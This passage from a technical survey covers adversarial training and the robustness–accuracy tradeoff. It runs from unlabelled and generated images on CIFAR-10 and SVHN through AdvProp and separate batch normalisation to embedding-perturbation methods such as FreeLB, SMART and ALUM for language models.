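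For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. To choose them, they trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh for everything else, and kept the 50,000 images it assigned to each of the ten with the highest confidence. They also removed near-copies of test images. The robust accuracies below are at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under their strongest attack.

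| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 96.0% | none reported |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

A fair comparison is between methods that used the same images. Robust training lowered clean accuracy by 11.1 points without the unlabelled images and by 6.7 points with them, so the extra images removed about 40% of the loss. Raghunathan and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training with PGD in the third step and reached 91.8% clean accuracy, a loss of 4.6 points. Robust accuracy with PGD was 58.5%, compared with 63.1% for the TRADES version in the same table.

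The way the networks trained also suggests a shortage of data. When Carmon and colleagues used only the labelled images, robust accuracy on test images fell towards the end of training while clean accuracy kept rising. Adding the unlabelled images eliminated this overfitting. Altering the labelled images more elaborately did not bring the same benefit. AutoAugment, a set of learned rules for altering images, raises clean accuracy to 97.4% in standard training of the same network, but in robust training clean accuracy was 84.5% with it and 84.8% without it.

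SVHN allows a closer test because its 531,000 extra images have true labels, which the researchers could remove or keep. They used a smaller network and a budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Clean, standard training | Clean, robust training | Robust accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
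| 604,000 labelled | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

With the unlabelled images, robust training matched standard self-training at 97.1%, eliminating the 1.9-point loss. With true labels for every image, standard training was again ahead, by 0.7 points, so more data still cut the loss by more than half. Both networks in the middle row learned from the same labels, 1.6% of which were wrong, and these errors may partly explain the tie by limiting the accuracy of both.

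Unlabelled images also helped when training used random noise instead of the attack, as in the certified results described earlier. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.1% to 93.2% on SVHN. True labels for the extra SVHN images would have given 93.6%.

Raghunathan and colleagues tested smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-40-2, which reached 94.63% clean accuracy after standard training. Clean images contributed half of the adversarial training loss.

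| ℓ∞ budget | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, robust self-training | Robust, adversarial training | Robust, robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.15% | 95.58% | 85.59% | 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 92.69% | 95.15% | 77.87% | 83.50% |

Robust self-training beat standard training at both budgets, but the standard network was trained without the unlabelled images. If those images had raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, as they did for the larger network, it would have reached about 95.0%, and robust self-training would still have matched or slightly exceeded it. A shortage of data could therefore account for the whole loss of accuracy at small budgets.

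They also tried rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts, perturbations that do not lower accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random perturbations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Which unlabelled images, and how many

More images help only if they are relevant. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* drew on the same large collection but selected images by search keyword and by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Clean accuracy was 86.0% with 100,000 extra images, 85.9% with 200,000 and 78.3% with 500,000. The paper attributes the drop to the many images in the largest set that fall outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained their selection classifier to reject such images, which may be why 500,000 images raised their clean accuracy.

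Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. This suggests diminishing returns, although they did not tune training for each amount. The number of true labels mattered less. When only 8,000 of the 50,000 images kept their labels, robust self-training matched the robust accuracy of the best networks that used every label.

Some of the loss seems recoverable without new images. In a comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, Interpolated Adversarial Training, a 2019 method that trains on blends of images, reached 93.6% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network from Mądry and colleagues had almost the same robust accuracy, 45.8%, but only 87.3% clean accuracy. A stronger attack might show a larger gap in robust accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with unlabelled images.

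### Does more data widen the gap or narrow it?

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy with few training images and lowered it with many. Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2019 that the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and they expected it to disappear with enough data. Taken as trends, the two findings conflict.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training probably helps accuracy on ordinary inputs a little when the training set is very small, harms it most at some intermediate size, and harms it less as the set grows further. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on between 1,250 and 50,000 images, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The loss of accuracy was largest for the smallest of these sets. But they mention that with far fewer images, about 100, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate than the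 standard one.

Such a curve is possible in theory. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* cites a proof by Chen and colleagues (2020) that, for small perturbations, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. For perturbations large enough to change the true answer, the gap never closes.

The size of the budget may therefore matter. Tsipras and colleagues plotted their curves for ℓ2 budgets, and their largest one on the full CIFAR-10 set, 320/255, is about as severe as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is twice the largest budget Raghunathan and colleagues used, so at that budget the loss might start to shrink only with more images than CIFAR-10 has.

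The two experiments gave similar results where they overlap. With all 50,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points in one and 1.9 in the other.

The two groups' results do conflict on MNIST. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on the full data set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about two points. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same budget with a small convolutional network and found no drop at any training-set size. In their experiments, adversarial training gave lower test error than standard training, most clearly with few images. Its robust accuracy on the full set was 91%, about a point higher than Tsipras and colleagues reported.

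Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to the random starting weights. They found that adversarial training converged much faster with Xavier initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, while standard training was unaffected. If they are right, the two-point loss on MNIST came from unfinished training rather than from robustness itself.

The forecast that the loss on CIFAR-10 will disappear is less certain. It extrapolates from a trend that ends at 50,000 images, when the gap was still above zero, and it covers only budgets up to 4/255. In the 2020 experiments, the same network could fit perturbed training images only at small budgets. At 8/255, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* found that robust accuracy with 200,000 extra images was low even on the training set, so the network was too small for the data. Tripling its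 depth from 34 to 106 layers raised robust accuracy from 53.4% to 56.3% under the paper's strongest attack, but raised clean accuracy only from 85.9% to 86.5%.

### Generated images and the gap that remains

Image generators can now supply an unlimited number of relevant images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained with synthetic images in 2025 is only 0.2 points less accurate on clean images than a standard WideResNet-28-10. The gap for TRADES in 2019 was 11 points. Part of this progress comes from the newer network, which would also improve standard training. The transformer is 3.7 points below the best standard classifier, so its real loss of accuracy is probably between almost zero and 3.7 points.

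The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues does not narrow this range, because a limit on robust accuracy does not determine how much clean accuracy a network must give up to reach it. The amount of data is no longer the only constraint, since Huang and colleagues raised clean accuracy by improving the training signal.

The average loss of accuracy on ImageNet is still 8.5 points, and almost all of the networks in that average were trained without additional data. ImageNet has over a million training images, but they are divided among 1,000 classes, so each class has fewer than 1,500, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

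## AdvProp: adversarial images that raise ImageNet accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ImageNet, but adversarial images can also raise it. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained networks on clean images and on adversarially perturbed copies with their true labels. Their method, AdvProp ("adversarial propagation"), uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image during training and only the layers for clean images afterwards.

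### Batch normalisation and mixed statistics

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. Training handles images in batches. For each channel, the output of one learned filter, the layer replaces a value v with

γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the batch. The network learns the scale γ and offset β along with its other parameters. The layer also keeps running averages of μ and σ and uses them at test time, so the output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

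Suppose a channel's values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has μ = 1 and σ = 1.41. After normalisation, the clean values have a mean of −0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.71, whereas in a batch of only clean images these would be 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues argued that such mixed statistics suit neither kind of image, and that this was why earlier attempts to train on both had lowered accuracy.

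### How AdvProp trains a network

AdvProp adds a second, auxiliary set of batch normalisation layers. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on the network with its auxiliary layers switched in, to make a perturbed copy of each image.
3. Pass the clean images through the main layers and the copies through the auxiliary ones, and compute the ordinary loss against the true labels for both.
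4. Add the two losses and update the network. All the other layers learn from both kinds of image.

At test time the auxiliary layers are removed, and every image passes through the main ones. The training attacks used ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, with one step at the smallest budget and five at the largest.

### Results by network size and attack strength

The main experiments used EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that increase in size from B0 to B7. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The last column gives results for networks that Xie and colleagues trained on the same mixture of images without the auxiliary layers.

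| Network | Standard training | AdvProp, 1/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 | Shared layers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| B1 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| B2 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| B4 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
| B6 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |

Small networks did better with the weak attack and large ones with the strong attack, perhaps because a small network has too little capacity to learn from hard examples. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of an even larger network, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, a record at the time for training without extra data.

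The paper's main gains use the best budget for each network, chosen on the same images used to measure the gain. This makes the gains of 0.2 points for B2 and B3 unconvincing. The result for B7 is more convincing, because every budget raised B7's accuracy by at least half a point.

Separate layers mattered most for the small networks. With shared layers, B0 to B4 were less accurate than with standard training, but B5 to B7 were more accurate. B7 gained 0.6 percentage points with shared layers and 0.7 with AdvProp. Separate layers helped B7 more on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs, where its accuracy was 37.7% with standard training, 40.4% with shared layers and 44.7% with AdvProp.

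Network size does not fully explain these results, because ResNet, an older design, lost accuracy with shared layers even when it was much deeper. Shared layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for the deeper ResNet-200, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Training on perturbed images alone lowered B7's accuracy to 83.5%. But when Xie and colleagues switched to clean images for the last part of training, B7 reached 84.8% without auxiliary layers, higher than it did with standard training. B3 recovered to 81.5%, slightly below its baseline.

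### Accuracy through the clean layers, robustness through the others

Xie and colleagues did not report robust accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the inventors of TRADES, measured it for the same design on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested it with AutoAttack. They also tried separating only some parts of the normalisation layers.

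| What is separate | Layers used at test time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | shared | 88.06% | 7.03% |
| Statistics, scales and offsets | clean | 94.91% | 0.10% |
| Statistics, scales and offsets | adversarial | 82.77% | 46.19% |
| Scales and offsets only | clean | 94.74% | 0.04% |
| Scales and offsets only | adversarial | 81.86% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | clean | 89.22% | 42.95% |
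| Statistics only | adversarial | 85.49% | 42.96% |

With AdvProp's full separation, the network has essentially no robustness when it uses its clean layers. Switching to the adversarial layers, with every filter unchanged, makes it robust but lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, about as much as adversarial training usually does at this budget.

Clean accuracy can therefore rise even when training uses true labels and multi-step attacks, as long as the path used after training does not have to be robust. The perturbed images still affect the filters that both paths share, where they seem to act as useful extra data. VAT networks trained with a one-step search were also accurate on clean images and had almost no robustness to PGD, although VAT has only one path.

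A separate path for adversarial images does not always raise clean accuracy. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal gave vision transformers a clean mode and a robust mode. On SVHN, the clean mode's accuracy rose from 97.88% to 98.38% when adversarial perturbations were limited to 1/255 in training, but fell to 96.18% when the limit was 8/255.

Weaker attacks did not protect clean accuracy either. On ImageNet, standard training reached 82.64% accuracy. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, training with a two-step attack raised accuracy in the clean mode to 83.56%, but training with either of two one-step attacks lowered it, to 81.31% and 81.00%. The one-step attacks also gave no robustness in the robust mode, probably because of catastrophic overfitting.

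### Separate statistics or separate parameters?

The CIFAR-10 table counts against the original explanation of AdvProp. Separate scales and offsets reproduce nearly the whole effect, even when the normalization statistics are computed over clean and adversarial images together. Separate statistics alone instead produce a network with moderate clean accuracy and similar robustness through either path.

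Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and perturbed images have very similar statistics when they pass through layers with the same scales and offsets. An earlier comparison had shown a large gap because it used different scales and offsets for each kind. Random noise shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of the same size but reduced accuracy far less. The gap of two standard deviations in the example above is probably much larger than the gap in a real network.

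The ImageNet experiments of Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had already supported the same conclusion. A ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched AdvProp's design in both modes. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from one image at a time, so it cannot mix those of clean and adversarial images, yet networks that used the same layer normalisation parameters for both still lost their robustness.

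For the vision transformer, separating only the classification token was enough. This token is a list of 768 learned numbers, out of the network's 86 million parameters, that enters the network alongside the image. With one token, the network had 83.56% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. With the other, it had 77.69% clean accuracy and 49.87% robust accuracy under PGD. Blending the two tokens gave intermediate results.

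Zhang and colleagues concluded that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and that a network needs some separate parameters for each. They then added a KL penalty between a fully shared network's clean and perturbed predictions, much as TRADES does, to make it give the same answer to both kinds of image. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 93.70% to 68.86% and raised robust accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60%. The networks with and without the penalty were both trained on clean and perturbed images with true labels, so the penalty caused the 25-point loss. The budget is twice the usual one, which probably exaggerates the effect.

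### Gains without batch normalisation

Vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp's original recipe does not apply to them. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) still raised the ImageNet accuracy of one, ViT-B/16, from 79.92% to 80.42% with ordinary pixel attacks at 4/255. They used the same parameters for clean and adversarial images.

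Training on images from the pyramid attack raised ImageNet accuracy further, to 81.71%. The attack adds together three perturbations, one that changes single pixels and two that change whole squares, 16 and 32 pixels wide. It can change single pixels by up to 6 brightness steps and the largest squares by up to 120. Changing a large square's brightness resembles a change in lighting and usually leaves the object recognisable, so the true label still fits. Random perturbations with the same structure reached only 80.06%, so searching for adversarial perturbations contributed most of the gain.

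The gain depended on how training used dropout, which randomly switches off units. Herrmann and colleagues switched off the same units for a clean image and its perturbed copy. When they used dropout only for the clean images, accuracy with the pyramid attack fell to 79.43%, below the baseline. A mismatch between the clean and perturbed passes can evidently lower accuracy even in a model with no batch statistics to mix.

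Training with pixel attacks lowered the accuracy of some networks. MLP-Mixer, a design without convolutions or attention, fell from 78.27% to 77.17% with pixel attacks but rose to 79.29% with the pyramid attack. Pixel attacks lowered a small transformer's accuracy by 1.5 points when training also used strong random image alterations, but raised it by 1.1 points when those alterations were weak.

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) describes a variant that learns one perturbation for all images instead of searching for a new one for each image. In one comparison it raised accuracy by 1.97 points, against 0.62 for the original pyramid attack, and took about a quarter less time. With a stronger baseline the gain was 0.3 to 0.4 points. Adversarial images can therefore improve clean accuracy without being the worst case for any particular image. Herrmann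 and colleagues say that robustness to attacks was not their concern, so their results do not show that one method can make a model both more accurate and robust.

### AR-AT: keeping the robust path

*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) aims for a single path through the network that is both accurate on ordinary images and robust to adversarial ones. Like AdvProp, its method, AR-AT, trains with two sets of batch normalisation layers, but after training it keeps the adversarial set and discards the clean one.

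The initial training objective combined the ordinary loss on clean and perturbed images with a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the clean image (z) and the perturbed one (z′). The gradient of this penalty opposed the gradient of the classification losses for more than 40% of the network's parameters. The penalty moves z′ towards z, which removes the effect of the perturbation, but it also moves z towards z′, which makes the representation of the clean image worse.

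A stop-gradient operation treats z as a constant, so only z′ moves. VAT does the same to the clean prediction. The table shows the effect of each change on a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Version | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 60.23% | 19.66% |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 61.55% | 20.15% |
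| With separate layers | 84.35% | 47.96% | 62.41% | 22.45% |
| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 67.04% | 22.25% |

On CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient made the two gradients agree much more (their cosine similarity rose from 0.06 to 0.68), but both accuracies fell, so conflicting gradients cannot be the main problem there. Separate layers helped on both data sets, and the stop-gradient then added 1.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. Waseda and colleagues say the separate layers solve the problem of mixed statistics. But those layers also have separate scales and offsets, so this experiment cannot distinguish their explanation from the one Zhang and colleagues prefer.

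The complete method penalises several layers and adds a small network that predicts z from z′. On CIFAR-10 it reached 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy, while PGD training reached 83.77% and 42.42%, and TRADES reached 81.25% and 48.54%. Relative to Bunzel's ResNet-18 baseline of 93.02%, it recovered about four of the nine points of clean accuracy that PGD training lost. When Waseda and colleagues restored the discarded clean layers, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%, so most of the remaining loss occurs on the robust path.

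They also rebuilt TRADES along these lines, which raised its clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and left robust accuracy unchanged. Their version includes a label loss on the perturbed images, which may explain some of the gain. With the stop-gradient but without separate layers, clean accuracy was only 80.90%. This agrees with Carmon and colleagues, who found that holding the clean prediction fixed makes no difference to TRADES by itself.

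### One network for a range of budgets

AdvProp has two settings, clean and adversarial. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, replaced them with a continuous range. Their Threat Conditional Network takes the expected perturbation budget as a second input, and a small added network converts it into a scale and an offset for each channel. Training draws budgets from 0 to 8/255, with extra weight on 0. The additions make a ResNet-18 only 4.6% larger.

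With the dial at 0, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 92.08% to 94.91%, depending on the network and on how often training used clean images. Standard training gave 95.09% for the ResNet-18 and 95.37% for a WideResNet-28-10, so this method did not raise clean accuracy as AdvProp did. The table shows the main ResNet-18 results, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
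|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| PGD training at mixed budgets, no dial | 87.59% | 39.21% |
| Threat Conditional Network, dial at 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| Threat Conditional Network, dial at 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

One set of weights covers the whole range only if the user adjusts the dial. The 93.85% and the 45.16% come from different settings, and the user must choose one without knowing whether an image has been attacked. Hou and Liu leave the problem of an unknown budget to later work.

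When set to 8/255, the conditional network still appears better than one given ordinary PGD training, by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The robustness advantage reverses under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 had 25.28% robust accuracy, compared with 31.29% for the network trained only for that budget. For the WideResNet, the figures were 24.47% and 37.51%.

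## Language models: perturbing word embeddings

On text, adversarial training usually raises accuracy, even when it uses true labels and several gradient steps. VAT usually does too. Most of these experiments make small changes to word embeddings, and researchers chose the size of change that gave the best accuracy on ordinary text. Training on sentences with replaced words, which is meant to make models resist attacks, lowers accuracy, as adversarial training does on photographs.

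### Why researchers perturb embeddings

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and replaces each with its embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that the model learns. Words with similar uses tend to get similar embeddings. Unlike a word, an embedding can be changed slightly, so gradient methods developed for pixels also work on embeddings.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied both adversarial and virtual adversarial training by perturbing word embeddings. They rescaled the embeddings so that each dimension had mean 0 and variance 1 across the training text. Without a fixed scale, the network could have made any perturbation harmless by learning very large embeddings.

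On film reviews, a perturbation of length 5 worked well for both methods. The average review had 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, so the typical length of a whole review's embeddings is √(239 × 256), or about 247. The perturbation is 2% as long. Even if all of it fell on one word, it would move that word less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated words (about 23).

Nearly every point the perturbation can reach therefore corresponds to no word, and nobody could produce such an input by typing. For this reason, Miyato and colleagues used their method only to smooth the classifier and did not present it as a defence.

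### Text classification with both methods

Their classifier was an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time. They first trained it to predict the next word. Adversarial training minimised the ordinary loss plus the loss on a one-step perturbation, both computed with the true label. VAT added its usual penalty to the ordinary loss and also used unlabelled texts where available. The researchers chose ε and the dropout rate for each method on held-out data. The last four columns give test error in per cent.

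| Data set | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial training | VAT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
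| DBpedia (Wikipedia topics) | 560,000 | none | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | none reported |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five data sets, and VAT lowered it on four. VAT's small lead on the first three may come from the unlabelled texts. On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues also tried random perturbations, which gave an error of 7.20% with the label loss on labelled reviews and 6.78% with the KL penalty on all reviews. That 0.42-point drop is larger than VAT's 0.30-point lead over adversarial training.

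DBpedia gives a cleaner comparison because both methods used the same labelled texts. On 70,000 test articles, VAT made about 21 fewer mistakes than adversarial training, a difference too small to show that either loss is better. Both made clearly fewer mistakes than the baseline.

On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT's error rate was 1.2 points higher than the baseline's, even though the researchers had tuned ε. They suggest that the penalty on unlabelled texts outweighed the ordinary loss because the labelled sentences were few and very short. The unlabelled texts also came from a different source, Amazon film reviews. Adding the label-based loss to VAT reduced the error rate to 16.6%.

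The two methods changed the embeddings in much the same way. In the baseline network, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", because the two words fit into the same sentences. "Bad" fell to 19th with adversarial training and 21st with virtual adversarial training.

### FreeLB, SMART and ALUM

By 2019 most research on text classification used transformers such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa. These models first learn to fill in hidden words in a large collection of text, which is called pre-training. Fine-tuning then adapts them to a task with labelled examples. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 added embedding perturbations to this process:

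| | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on perturbed text | true label | KL divergence in both directions, no label | VAT's label-free penalty |
| Search | two or three gradient steps | one gradient step | one gradient step |
| Bound | ℓ2 length, usually 0.15 to 0.6, tuned for each task | 0.00001 per value | 0.00001 per value |
| Main use | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | pre-training |

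FreeLB uses true labels, so it is adversarial training in the terminology of the earlier sections. *TAVAT* (2020), however, counts it as virtual adversarial training because FreeLB's perturbed embeddings are "virtual" examples that match no real words.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the parameter gradients from every point its search passes through, starting with a random one. PGD training uses only the last and strongest perturbation. FreeLB therefore trains on a mixture of weaker and stronger perturbations with almost no extra computation.

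FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score on GLUE from 78.3 to 79.4. GLUE is a collection of nine language tasks that includes judging sentiment, grammar and whether one sentence implies another. FreeLB also raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8, and both of these scores came from ensembles of several networks.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) combines a smoothness penalty with a second penalty that keeps the model's predictions on unperturbed text close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. The second penalty is meant to stop fine-tuning from erasing what the model learned in pre-training.

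*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) moved VAT's penalty into pre-training with a method called ALUM. ALUM gives the penalty a weight of 10 in pre-training and 1 in fine-tuning. The scores below are for RoBERTa-large on GLUE's development sets, the held-out data that researchers can score themselves. All are percentage accuracies except CoLA's, which is a correlation multiplied by 100. The ALUM row combines adversarial pre-training with ordinary fine-tuning.

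| Method | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 90.2 | 94.7 | 86.6 | 96.4 | 68.0 |
| PGD training with labels | 90.5 | 94.9 | 87.4 | 96.4 | 69.7 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 95.0 | 88.1 | 96.8 | 71.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 70.6 |
| ALUM | 90.9 | 95.1 | 87.3 | 96.6 | 68.2 |

Even plain PGD training with true labels never scored below standard fine-tuning in these experiments. FreeLB did better still, partly because it dropped the same units at every step of the search for a perturbation. It scored 88.1 on RTE and 71.1 on CoLA this way, compared with 87.1 and 69.3 when the dropped units changed between steps. Herrmann and colleagues found a similar effect with vision transformers.

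### How much of the gain is real

The largest gains are on the tasks with the least training data, where scores are least reliable. RTE has only 2,500 training examples. When Zhu and colleagues repeated standard fine-tuning five times with different random seeds, its RTE score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs could score far above a typical run when only the seed changed, especially on small data sets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) still found significant variation between seeds on many tasks in GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE.

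The evidence for these gains is weaker on test sets than on development sets. FreeLB's gain on CoLA shrank from 3.1 points on the development set to 0.2 on the test set. SMART scored 92.0 on RTE's development set but 87.9 on its test set, where the RoBERTa ensemble scored 88.2. Comparing a single SMART network with an ensemble is unfair to SMART, but the test set does not confirm its development-set gain of more than five points.

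SMART's gain also does not come from the smoothness penalty alone. Jiang and colleagues removed each component in turn from a version based on BERT-base:

| Version | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 |
| Without the penalty on changes from earlier versions | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 |

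On RTE, either component alone gave nearly the whole gain. The smoothness penalty mattered more on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples and more reliable scores. SMART also improved most on the MNLI examples whose human annotators disagreed. This is consistent with the logistic example above, in which a label-free penalty pushes the model less toward confident predictions on ambiguous inputs. However, the experiment did not compare SMART with a label-based method.

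SMART's perturbations are so small that it is hard to see how smoothing could explain the improvement. A 100-token text in BERT-base has 76,800 embedding values, so a bound of 0.00001 on each allows an ℓ2 length of at most 0.0028. FreeLB's usual bounds are about 50 to 200 times larger. Because the penalty in the quadratic formula grows with the square of the length, it would be thousands of times weaker at SMART's length than at FreeLB's.

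Dropout may be part of the answer. If it switched off different units for the clean and perturbed text, the KL penalty would also encourage predictions that do not depend on particular units. R-Drop, a later method, is designed to do this without any perturbation.

Liu and colleagues gave better evidence that ALUM's gains did not come from extra training time. They compared ALUM with a BERT model trained for about as long without the penalty. On the question-answering test SQuAD 1.1, ALUM had an F1 score of 90.8 and the control had 89.6. On the harder SQuAD 2.0 the scores were 80.2 and 77.8, and on MNLI they were 85.8 and 85.0. Further pre-training of RoBERTa-large without the penalty did not improve it.

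ALUM also improved results on tests designed to mislead language models. It raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on one of them, ANLI, from 49.7% to 57.0%. These tests contain fixed examples, though, and an attack aimed at the ALUM-trained model could lower its accuracy much more.

Later experiments also found gains from the original label-based method, though smaller ones. Ni, Li and Kao (2022), in *R-AT*, tested it on three older kinds of network, with five runs on each of four data sets. Average accuracy rose from 70.68% to 71.31% for the first network, from 72.15% to 72.44% for the second and from 73.40% to 73.68% for the third. Their own method adds a KL penalty between two predictions for the same perturbed text, made with different units dropped out. It raised the averages to 72.95%, 73.14% and 74.52%. On GLUE, BERT-base scored 79.6 with their method and 79.4 with FreeLB.

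### Does leaving out the label help?

Comparing FreeLB with SMART does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the methods also differ in how they search for and bound perturbations, and SMART adds a second penalty. Liu and colleagues say that the label-free loss works better, particularly when labels are noisy. Labels are noisy in pre-training because the label is the hidden word, and another word would often fit just as well. The evidence they give is that pre-training benefited from a heavier penalty, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two losses.

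Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) reran both methods on six data sets in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*. VAT on word embeddings beat adversarial training on all six, with F1 scores of 92.21 and 89.65 respectively on IMDB, but only VAT had unlabelled data. They also perturbed the network's attention scores, which determine how much weight each word gets. When both methods had only labelled data, VAT performed about as well as adversarial training.

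Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with each loss, using three gradient steps and a maximum perturbation length of 0.003 (ℓ2) for both. They also trained on texts with replaced words, and on texts translated into another language and back. Attack success is the average share of texts on which four word-replacement attacks succeeded, so lower is better. MR is the same collection of short reviews as Rotten Tomatoes.

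| Training method | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 85.27% | 93.49% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings, with labels | 86.59% | 93.80% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| Perturbed embeddings, without labels | 86.49% | 93.24% | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| Replaced words (A2T) | 83.58% | 92.59% | 56.1% | 59.5% |
| Replaced words (A2T-MLM) | 83.90% | 92.70% | 57.2% | 49.2% |
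| Replaced words (BERT-Attack) | 84.61% | 92.63% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 93.44% | 56.5% | 41.6% |

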